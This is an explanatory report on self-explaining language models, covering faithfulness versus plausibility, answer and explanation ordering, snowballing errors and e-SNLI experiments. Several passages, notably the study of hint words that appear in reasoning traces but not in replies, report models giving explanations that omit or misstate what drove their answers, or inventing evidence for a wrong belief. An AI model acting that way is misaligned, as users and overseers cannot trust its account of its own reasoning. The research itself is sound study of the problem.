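# Self-explaining models: generating an answer and its explanation together, and why this suits large language models

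## What a self-explaining model is

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that outputs a prediction together with an explanation of that prediction in ordinary language. Suppose such a model must name the relation between two sentences, "A woman is walking in the park" and "There is nobody in the park". It answers "contradiction" and adds that a woman is a person, so the park is not empty. "Contradiction" is the prediction, and the remark about the woman is a self-explanation because the same model produced both.

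Researchers call this task natural language inference. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The right label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if it does neither. Much of the research uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added explanations written by crowd workers. In an example similar to the earlier park example, they note that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A true and relevant reason can therefore fit two opposite labels. In the earlier example, only the added clause, that the park is not empty, ties the reason to one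 of them.

Most models that produce such outputs today are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and writes by choosing a piece, appending it and repeating. Developers first train it on a huge body of text. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a base model. They then usually train the base model further on instructions and human feedback to make an assistant.

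A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The label "contradiction" and the sentence about the woman are both sequences of tokens, and the network produces them by the same kind of step.

A prompt is the text the model receives before it begins to write. Here it would contain the two sentences and an instruction to name their relation and give a reason. A different prompt can give the same network a different task without changing its weights.

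*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reproduces real outputs of this kind, along with the probabilities behind each label. In one example, the premise describes a man and a woman in sandals walking by a fence, and the hypothesis is "they are going for a walk". The model put 74.3% on neutral, 25.6% on entailment and nothing on contradiction, so it predicted neutral, while the dataset's label is entailment. Yet the model's explanation was that the walking was consistent with the idea of going for a walk. Someone who saw only that explanation might well guess that the model had chosen entailment. The same network produces the prediction and the explanation, but they are separate outputs and can disagree.

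### Two older approaches

Interpretability is the study of how to explain models in terms people understand. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as split between two camps with incompatible beliefs.

One camp builds intrinsically interpretable models, whose structure serves as the explanation. The standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. A tree for the park pair might first check whether the hypothesis contains "nobody" or a similar word and, if so, whether the premise mentions a person. If both are true, the branch ends in "contradiction". The path through the tree explains the answer, and it can't misdescribe the computation because it is the computation. Researchers in this camp hold that only models designed to be explainable can be explained faithfully, and that such models can perform as well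 as opaque ones.

Madsen and colleagues object that basic models such as trees are not competitive with pre-trained language models, and that designers of the more capable alternatives usually constrain only part of the network. Attention, for example, computes a weighted sum over positions in the text. The weights are easy to read, but in the classic designs a recurrent network has already mixed information between words before the weights apply, so a large weight at the position of "nobody" need not mean that this word mattered.

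The other camp works post hoc. Developers train a network for accuracy alone, and someone then applies a separate method to the finished product. The usual example is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The simplest version, leave-one-out, consists of deleting a word and seeing how far the output moves: if the probability of "contradiction" drops sharply when "nobody" disappears, "nobody" gets a high score. (It also leaves the network with "There is in the park", a kind of sentence it rarely met in training, which is a known weakness of the method.) Gradient methods avoid the deletion. They compute

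s_j = ∂f(x)/∂x_j,

where f(x) is the model's output, for instance the probability of "contradiction", and x_j is the numerical representation of word j. A large value means that a small change to that word's representation would move the output a lot.

Post-hoc methods are attractive because they apply to almost any network, but their record is poor. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps, which are attribution scores drawn over an image, look nearly the same after many of the network's layers are randomised. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a method with this property explains nothing about the model. Madsen and colleagues add that attribution methods claimed to be faithful often disagree with one another, and that researchers in the field repeatedly propose methods and then debunk them.

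### A model developed to explain itself

Madsen and colleagues conclude that neither camp has been fruitful, and they look for ways to develop flexible, high-performing networks that can also be explained. One idea is to train the network so that an outside explanation method is faithful to it. Another is to train it so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure. The self-explaining model is more radical because it needs no outside method. They define it as a model that "directly outputs both its prediction and an explanation for that prediction", and they name instruction-tuned language models as the most common case.

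Proponents of self-explaining models believe that training can make a model represent its own reasoning and describe it accurately. They also believe that the ability to explain does not make the model's ordinary predictions worse. Researchers can test this second belief by comparing accuracy with and without explanations. The first is a stronger claim and much harder to test, and the case for the approach depends on it.

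A self-explaining model has an advantage over a separate explainer because it has more direct access to the computation behind the prediction. An attribution method works from outside the network, with inputs, outputs and derivatives. A network that writes its own explanation can in principle draw on all of the logic that produced the prediction, and at the very least the same weights produce both. However, the network may not use this information in its explanation.

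Madsen and colleagues object that the explanation comes from the same black box it is supposed to clarify, and they call the approach potentially "quite dangerous" for that reason. A self-explanation has to describe the model's reasoning, not just the world. "A woman is a person" would be true even if the network had never used it. They also argue that training makes the problem worse. People supply the examples of good explanations but cannot see how the network operates, so training pushes the model towards convincing explanations, whether or not they are accurate. In 2024 they knew of no solution, though later training experiments bear on the point. Their paper is a position paper without experiments, and they describe all the new directions in it as first and foremost ideas.

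The proposal for self-explaining models is credited to Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*. Elton traces the idea of a system with two outputs, a decision and an explanation, to research on expert systems in the 1980s. His argument starts from the fact that people trust each other even though brains are also opaque, partly because people can explain their decisions. An explanation supports this trust only if the listener believes that the speaker is not being deceptive and that the explanation matches what went on in the speaker's brain.

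His main example shows how easily a machine can miss that condition. Two research groups had built networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not, and that also score visual attributes of the nodule such as its sphericity and margin. Both groups presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis, because the two output branches join near the base of the network. Elton objects that neither group gave evidence that the attributes had anything to do with the diagnosis. He proposes a check at the layer where the branches part. For each attribute A_j one computes

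R(A_j) = Σ_i MI(L_i, D) × MI(L_i, A_j),

where D is the diagnosis, L_i is the activity of unit i in that layer, and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells about another. The score is high when the same units carry information about both the diagnosis and the attribute. It would catch a network whose two branches draw on unrelated units. It could not establish that the attribute drove the diagnosis, because a unit may carry information about both without the one depending on the other. Elton also wants the system to report its confidence in both outputs, and to warn the user when an input lies outside the range of its training data.

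### A wider and a narrower sense

The term "self-explaining" has covered much more than explanations in text. Elton's nodule networks, for example, output scores. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, apply the term to any approach that generates the explanation at the same time as the prediction, using information the model emits while predicting. Decision trees, rule-based systems and attention weights all count. Of the 50 papers in their survey, 36 use self-explaining approaches, but at most six of those present the explanation in natural language. The largest group, 22 papers, scores the importance of input features.

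This report uses the narrower sense of the term, in which the same model makes the prediction and explains it in ordinary language, either before or after the answer. Danilevsky and colleagues count a decision tree as self-explaining, but this report calls it intrinsically interpretable. The narrower sense also excludes a second network that learns to write explanations for another network's predictions, which Zhao and colleagues also distinguish from language models explaining themselves.

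A decision tree's path always shows how the tree reached its answer, but a chatbot's free-text explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate. A reader who confuses these two senses of "self-explaining" may trust the chatbot's explanation as much as the tree's path.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms for that difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction. Because faithfulness depends on the model as well as the explanation, the same sentence can be faithful coming from one model and unfaithful coming from another.

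In the park example, a network might have learned a shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody", whatever the premise. It would get the park pair right, and could then write that a woman is a person, so the park is not empty. That explanation is true, relevant and convincing, but it does not describe how the network reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

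This shortcut is available in SNLI because the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses often produced a contradiction by simply negating the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, list "nobody" among the strong indicators of that label. Their classifier, given only the hypotheses, labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the training data, all in pairs labelled contradiction. A small network that he trained on hypotheses alone reached 61.6% accuracy, and the same architecture reached 89.4% with both sentences, so the premise does contribute. But neither figure shows which pairs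 a network solves by comparing the sentences and which it solves by spotting a word.

We can find out by changing the premise to "There are no people in the park" and keeping the hypothesis the same. A network that compares the two sentences should switch to "entailment", but the shortcut network will still answer "contradiction". This kind of altered input is called a counterfactual.

Suppose the shortcut network instead wrote, "The second sentence contains the word 'nobody'." That explanation would be faithful, but most readers would find it a poor reason, since plenty of sentences containing "nobody" are true. A developer would still learn far more from it than from the remark about the woman. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right. For example, if the model had wrongly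 answered "neutral" because the two sentences might describe different parks, some readers would have found that explanation convincing.

Plausibility and faithfulness are distinct but not opposites. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them on e-SNLI and a second dataset, using a small sample and GPT-4o as the judge of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to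 tell would not need the explanation.

They also reject a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the network computed, so a critic can always find some input on which the explanation and the computation differ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* still treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. For example, a real network might respond strongly to "nobody" and more weakly to the woman in the premise. The sentence about the woman would then be a partial account of the network's answer that leaves out the larger influence.

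## How one model writes both an answer and an explanation

A large language model writes its answer and its explanation by repeating the same step. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and a small program picks one of those tokens and appends it to the text. This continues until the program picks a token that marks the end.

Write x for the prompt and w_1, w_2, …, w_n for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

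p(w_1, …, w_n | x) = p(w_1 | x) × p(w_2 | x, w_1) × … × p(w_n | x, w_1, …, w_{n−1}).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the prompt contains the park pair from the previous section and asks for a label followed by a reason. At the first step, the network might assign a probability of 0.80 to "contradiction", 0.15 to "neutral" and 0.05 to "entailment" (all numbers for the park pair here and below are invented). If the program picks "contradiction", it adds that word to the text, and words about a woman being a person become likely. If it picks "neutral", a remark about two different parks becomes likely. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

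Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, showed that this requires little machinery. They started from T5, a Google model that treats every task as text in and text out, and left the loss function, training procedure and decoding procedure unchanged. For a film review that complained about the acting, they trained the model to write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They put the word "explain" at the front of the input when they wanted a reason and omitted it when they wanted only a label, so the same model learned both tasks and could also train on examples without explanations. WT5 writes the label as the first part of its output, whereas two years earlier Camburu and colleagues had used a classifier for the label and a separate decoder for the explanation.

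### Two orders and two distributions

Let y be the answer and e the explanation. A model that predicts first and explains afterwards follows

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y).

A model that explains first follows

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | x, e).

Each factor is a product of next-token probabilities. In the first formula, the answer depends only on x, and the explanation depends on x and the answer. In the second, the explanation depends only on x, and the answer can depend on x and the explanation.

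Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives both formulas, with separate parameters for the predicting and explaining parts, and adds a third, p(y, e | x), for a single model that learns to predict and explain together. A model that writes from left to right still has to write either the answer or the explanation first. Diffusion language models are an exception, because they fill in positions in a text over several passes and need not go from left to right. As *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) points out, the order of their output no longer shows the order of the reasoning. The rest of this section concerns left-to-right models.

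Probability theory allows either factorisation of the same joint distribution. Suppose the model explains the park pair first. With probability 0.7 it writes a relevant explanation, after which "contradiction" has probability 0.95. With probability 0.3 it writes an irrelevant one, say about the weather, after which "contradiction" has probability 0.40. Multiplying gives every combination:

| | "contradiction" | another label | total |
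|---|---|---|---|
| relevant explanation | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.700 |
| irrelevant explanation | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.300 |
| total | 0.785 | 0.215 | 1.000 |

Overall, the model answers "contradiction" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785. It can produce the same table by answering first. It would answer "contradiction" with probability 0.785 and then give a relevant explanation with probability 0.665/0.785, or about 0.85. After another label, it would give a relevant explanation with probability 0.035/0.215, or about 0.16.

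However, a real model need not follow the same table in both orders, because a prompt that asks for the label first is a different x. In our example, the network gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 at its first step under that prompt, not 0.785, so the two prompt formats lead to different distributions. Once the program has picked the label, later text cannot change it.

The averages 0.785 and 0.80 are close, but individual runs can differ far more. When the model explains first, three runs in ten contain an irrelevant explanation, and in those runs the probability of "contradiction" is below 0.5.

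Counting probabilities shows why the two orders may disagree. Take texts of two words, each either "yes" or "no". The probabilities of the four possible texts add up to 1, so three numbers fix the whole distribution. A left-to-right model gives exactly three: the probability that the first word is "yes", and the probability that the second is "yes" after each possible first word. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) gives the count for any vocabulary V and length L. A next-token model has |V|^L − 1 free probabilities, exactly as many as one joint distribution needs. A masked language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text, has many more, and they can contradict each other.

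*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a small example of how a model's probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 as the second word, and 0.9 as the first word when the second is "yes". The text "yes yes" then has probability 0.81. If the same model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, and 0.1 as the second word when the first is "yes", the text has probability 0.01, and no single distribution allows both values.

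Prompting a chatbot in two formats creates a similar surplus. "Contradiction, because a woman is a person" and "A woman is a person, so contradiction" are different strings, and the network computes their probabilities separately. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a true joint distribution would give a text the same probability under any order of factorisation, and notes that studies of trained models have found discrepancies.

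Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured how much the format changes the answers. They had three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, play US residents with a given party and housing situation. The models stated whether they would support and vote for affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. Each model received 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice before a brief explanation, and a choice after one. This gave 360 comparisons between each explanation format and the bare choice. The table shows how often the answers agreed.

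| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Explaining first changed more than a third of Gemma's answers. The first column serves as a control, because an explanation that comes after the choice can't have affected it. Phi-4 still changed a fifth of its answers in that format, so those changes must come from the altered instructions and the randomness of separate runs. Phi-4's share of changed answers was only about nine percentage points higher when it explained first. The table shows that order affects answers, but not which order gives better ones, because the questions ask for opinions.

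### How training weighs the two parts

Developers can teach a model to write both parts by training it on examples with a label and an explanation from a person. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the tokens in the examples. For an answer of m tokens followed by an explanation of n tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ_{i=1}^{m} log p(y_i | x, y_{<i}) − Σ_{j=1}^{n} log p(e_j | x, y, e_{<j}),

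where y_{<i} stands for the answer tokens before the i-th, and e_{<j} for the explanation tokens before the j-th. For the other order, the explanation sum drops y from its conditions and the answer sum gains e.

The loss gives every token equal weight. If the label takes one token and the explanation takes twenty, the label contributes one of 21 terms, or just under 5% of the loss if the terms are about the same size. Its actual share depends on how hard each token is to predict. When that share is small, training may improve the wording of explanations a lot but the accuracy of labels only a little.

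Camburu and colleagues ran into this imbalance and gave each part a weight:

L = α × L_answer + (1 − α) × L_explanation.

They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on held-out pairs. At that value, the label makes up less than 60% of the loss because the explanation part is still a sum over many words. In the 21-token example, the label's share would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 20), or 7%. For the label to make up half the loss, α would have to be 20/21, or about 0.95. A developer could instead divide each part by its number of tokens before weighting, and α would then be the label's share if the terms were of equal size.

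Changing α doesn't make the explanation more faithful, because both parts of the loss compare the model's text only with a person's text.

### One model or two

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pipelines from self-explaining models by what each network outputs. In a pipeline, a task model produces the answer tokens and a second network, the explainer, produces the explanation tokens, whereas a self-explaining model produces both as a single sequence.

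An explainer that comes second may have no connection with any prediction. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, trained networks to justify answers to questions about images. In one example, the question is why a person is pointing at another, and the answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes. The network received the correct answer along with the question and the image information, and its loss covered only the explanation's tokens (α was zero in the notation above). It could explain why the answer was right, but it made no prediction of its own.

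The explainer can also come first. In one of their designs, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation from the two sentences, and a second network to predict the label from the explanation alone. The label then follows p(y | e), without x. Unlike a single language model, this design guarantees that the second network can't bypass the explanation and use the word "nobody" in the hypothesis. However, the second network can't reliably predict the label from an explanation such as "A woman is a person", which fits both entailment and contradiction. The guarantee also doesn't cover the first network, which might have used the "nobody" shortcut and phrased its explanation so that the label "contradiction" follows.

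A single language model has access to the input while writing both the answer and the explanation, so it can produce the answer without relying on the explanation. But whichever part it writes second can also use the computation that produced the first.

### What later tokens can read

Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds a list of numbers for every position in the text, its internal state at that position. Attention carries information between positions. To update the state at the newest position, the network computes

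Σ_i a_i v_i,

where v_i is a value that it derived from the state at position i and a_i is a weight. The weight is large when a "query" from the newest position matches a "key" from position i, and the weights add up to 1. The software normally keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory so that the network doesn't have to recompute them.

Suppose the model has answered "contradiction" and is now writing its reason. The network computed the probability of "contradiction" at the last position of the prompt, and the states there may still carry information about what raised that probability. If the word "nobody" raised it, the explanation might reflect this, because its tokens can attend to those states. A separate explainer that receives only the text cannot use them. When the explanation comes first, the answer can likewise draw on the states computed for the explanation.

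This access has gaps. At each layer, attention reads earlier positions at the same depth in the stack, so the output of the last layer, from which the network computes the label's probabilities, never reaches a later token directly. The program also draws the label at random outside the network, and no internal state records that draw. If it picks "neutral", which had a probability of 0.15, the model will still write a reason for "neutral", although part of the true explanation is that the program drew an unlikely token.

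Attention also has no built-in test of relevance. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) describes it as retrieval by association, with no operation that checks whether the retrieved content holds in the present case. The text also contains the word "contradiction" and both sentences, so a network could write a good reason from the visible words alone, much as the explainer of Marasović and colleagues did. The network can access its earlier computation, but a fluent and fitting explanation doesn't show that it did so. Testing this requires measurements inside the model.

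### When the answer comes first

An answer at the start of the text becomes part of the input for everything that follows, even if it is wrong. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Justifying a wrong answer to any of these requires a specific false claim, such as a factorisation of a prime number.

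GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of cases and ChatGPT in 98.40%. GPT-4 got 83.40% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.13%, and each wrong answer came with a justification. In one case GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and factored it as 13 × 745. The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new session, for example whether 13 divides 9677. GPT-4 recognised 87.03% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67.37%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model would not otherwise make.

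They give two reasons for the effect. First, questions like these need several steps of computation, but a model that opens with "Yes" or "No" has only one step to find the answer. Second, once the model has written "No", the most coherent continuation is one that supports it. When they appended "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell to 3.87% and ChatGPT's to 9.40%. Sampling at a higher temperature hardly changed the error rates.

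The correct answer was the same throughout each set, "yes" for the primes and "no" for the other two, so a model that favoured one word could have a very high error rate. GPT-4's 83.40% is far worse than guessing, and a balanced set might have given a very different figure. The recognition rates have a similar problem, because the right reply to a question about a false claim was usually "no". A model that tended to say "no" to such questions would seem to recognise many of its own mistakes.

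The usual training setup also tends to teach a model to stick with its first answer. In their version of predict-then-explain, Camburu and colleagues put the correct label before the explanation during training and the model's own predicted label before it at test time. A model trained this way learns to support whichever label comes first, and gets no practice in writing "contradiction" and then withdrawing it. This is an example of exposure bias, in which a model learns from correct text but must then continue its own text, including any mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct solution.

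Sadi and colleagues retested snowballing with a control that the original experiment lacked. They asked three newer models 200 obscure factual questions each and collected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They then replaced the first wrong fact in each answer with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so the fact already in the text influenced what came next.

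But a different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one. The models continued 97 answers after both kinds of replacement. Of these, 54.6% had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong fact, a difference that chance could easily explain. When asked the question alone, the models answered only 2 of the 111 items correctly, so on these questions they weren't supporting a mistake despite knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues had chosen claims that the models could often check, so both results can be right. The retest is small, and one model with 7 billion parameters supplied 72 of its 111 items. A direct test would repeat the replacement on questions that each model answers correctly when asked them alone.

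Another experiment by Sadi and colleagues shows how strongly a statement in the prompt can influence a transformer's answer. They planted a false fact, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements. They then compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family that uses a different mechanism in place of attention. In 279 of the cases with longer texts, the largest models of both families had answered correctly without the text. With the text, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of these cases and Mamba in 210. The prompts included worked examples that asked for answers from the text only, so the models may partly have been following instructions. The models were also small, and none had been tuned as an assistant. Still, if a false statement from someone else can outweigh what a model has learned, a false answer that the model wrote itself may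 well do the same.

### When the explanation comes first

Explaining first means the model doesn't have to commit to a label at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the explanation. In p(y | x, e), the network receives the explanation as input but may give it little or no weight. In the invented example above, the explanation did affect the answer, since the model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 after a relevant explanation and 0.40 after an irrelevant one. If both probabilities had been 0.80, the explanation would have made no difference to the answer, even if it sounded convincing.

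*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) gives an example of a model whose answer contradicts its reasoning. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band, the model arrived at Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but then answered Fred Hager. Both are wrong, as the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. A reader can spot this mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the answer. It is much harder to detect cases where the two agree but the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

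Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a case of this harder kind with a single question: the car wash is 100 metres away, so should I walk or drive to wash my car? Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there. Jo ran an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, 210 times across five sets of instructions. It recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times, and neither 6 times. Letting the model reason at length first barely helped. Under every set of instructions, 85% to 100% of sampled runs were still wrong. In one typical run, the model considered walking speed, weather and effort, but only briefly mentioned where the car might be parked.

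Nine of the ten correct answers came after extended reasoning, so it sometimes helped. Jo's first attempt had suggested a much larger benefit, but that was an artefact of a length limit that cut off some runs before they reached an answer. One question and one small model are too little to estimate how common the failure is, but they show that a long, orderly text before the answer doesn't always determine the answer.

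*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how models decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The researchers sampled eight reasoning texts for each request, cut them off at various lengths and measured how often the model refused after each fragment. If the reasoning shaped the decision, different texts for the same request should sometimes lead to different decisions. They conclude that models may not use the reasoning to deliberate in the way people expect, since the decision is often already evident in the network's early internal states.

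A model can also commit to a belief before it finishes reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles and traces each failure in a sample of long reasoning texts to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The belief formed in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning built on it. Even after finding the correct solution, a model could return to the wrong belief and invent evidence for it.

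*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) measured where wrong answers first appear in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On average, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the text at low reasoning effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The researchers take this as a sign of confirmation bias. However, high effort produces longer texts. If those texts were about 2.7 times as long, the wrong answer would have appeared after about the same number of tokens in both.

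### The reasoning trace, the answer and the explanation

Many current assistants are reasoning models, which write a long working text before they reply. Three outputs are then involved: the reasoning trace r, the answer y, and the explanation e that the model gives the user. If the reply opens with the answer, the whole output follows

p(r, y, e | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) × p(e | x, r, y).

A model that reasons before answering writes a reasoning trace, then the answer, then an explanation for the user. This explanation is still predict-then-explain, because it comes after the answer. Depending on the product, the user may see the full trace, a summary of it or none of it.

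The trace and the explanation also have different purposes. Sun notes that researchers introduced step-by-step reasoning mainly to improve performance, and only later treated it as an explanation. For the park pair, the trace might read, "The second sentence has 'nobody', so probably contradiction. Check: a woman is a person, so yes." The reply might read, "Contradiction, because a woman is a person and the park is therefore not empty." The explanation matches part of the trace but omits "nobody", the word that prompted the first guess. When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, the same visible text serves as both the trace and the explanation.

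Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning trace with the visible reply in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young kept the 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested, then searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

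| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and reply | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |

The trace-only share varied widely between models. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, and none of the 819 replies from GPT-OSS-120B contained a hint word. Results also varied by type of hint. A professor's opinion was mentioned in both the trace and the reply in 58.8% of cases, while hints about improperly obtained information appeared only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

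Word matching is imprecise, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The list included everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand tokens can easily contain by accident, and a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. A reply that gives only an answer also counts as omitting the hint, and some models would have chosen the same wrong option without any hint. Still, accidental matches can't easily explain why models with similar tasks and similarly long traces differ so much in their replies. Showing users the trace wouldn't solve the whole problem either, since in 11.8% of cases neither the trace nor the reply contained any of the words.

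## Experiments with models trained on human-written explanations

From 2016 to about 2021, researchers who wanted a network to explain its answers usually trained it on explanations written by people. This training is now mostly unnecessary, because a large language model will give reasons when asked. The older experiments are still useful because they compared several designs on the same data and often measured them against people's own explanations.

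Some of the first systems worked on images. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built one that names the species of a bird in a photograph and justifies the name in a sentence. It might call a bird a western grebe because of its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. A classifier supplied the label, and a recurrent network wrote the sentence from the image and the label. Training made the sentence resemble descriptions by people and also rewarded it by

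R(s) = p(C | s),

the probability that a separate text classifier gave to the correct species C after reading only the sentence s. A sentence about a white bird with grey wings fits many species, so it earned little.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which describes how a network reached its output, from justification, which describes how the image supports that output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts. For example, a bird's red eye can justify the label "western grebe" even if the classifier relied on the water around the bird. In 2018, Park and colleagues presented two datasets of written explanations, one for questions about images and one for recognising activities. Camburu and colleagues describe that work as very similar to their own.

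### e-SNLI

To build e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a pair of sentences with its correct label and highlighted the words that mattered for the label. The worker then explained why the label was right, using at least half of the highlighted words. The web page rejected explanations of fewer than three tokens and copies of either sentence. The researchers asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women."

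Workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, or about 600,000 in total. (The average per worker must be nearer 100, because the paper's figure of 860 would give a total of more than five million.) About 11% of the explanations followed an uninformative template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and workers had to rewrite them. The researchers then graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate for entailment was 19.55%, partly because workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

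Correct explanations were much harder to produce by shortcut than correct labels. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, they counted 66 correct labels but only 6.83 correct explanations. A network that writes a correct explanation has therefore probably used the premise to write it. But a network that produces both a label and an explanation could still infer the label from a word in the hypothesis, such as "nobody", and use the premise only for the explanation.

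They then compared their predict-then-explain model with the explain-then-predict design described earlier, in which an explainer generates the explanation and a separate classifier predicts the answer from that explanation alone. One version of the explainer used attention over the words of the two sentences.

| Design | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | none written |
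| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

This table does not establish that writing the explanation first makes it better. The researchers selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the explainers for how well they predicted human explanations. Attention alone added 14 points. Each figure in the last column comes from the first 100 test pairs, and the 34.68% covers only the 80 that the model labelled correctly, so the margin of error is around ten percentage points.

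The classifier recovered the correct label 96.83% of the time when it read the human explanations of the test pairs, so these explanations almost always reveal the label. Its accuracy was about 15 points lower with generated explanations, so the explainer caused most of the wrong labels.

The classifier also got many labels right from bad explanations. An explanation's wording can indicate the label even when its content is wrong. In one test pair, the premise is that a doctor and her assistant are looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. An explain-then-predict model wrote that a person cannot be looking "at a medical and a book at the same time". This is nonsense, but people often explain contradictions by saying that someone cannot do two things at once, and the classifier correctly answered "contradiction".

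Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that explain-then-predict resembles explaining after the fact. An explainer trained to justify the correct label must first predict that label. The form of its explanation can then reveal the label, so the classifier only has to recognise the form. On this view, the explainer determines the label before it generates the first word of the explanation.

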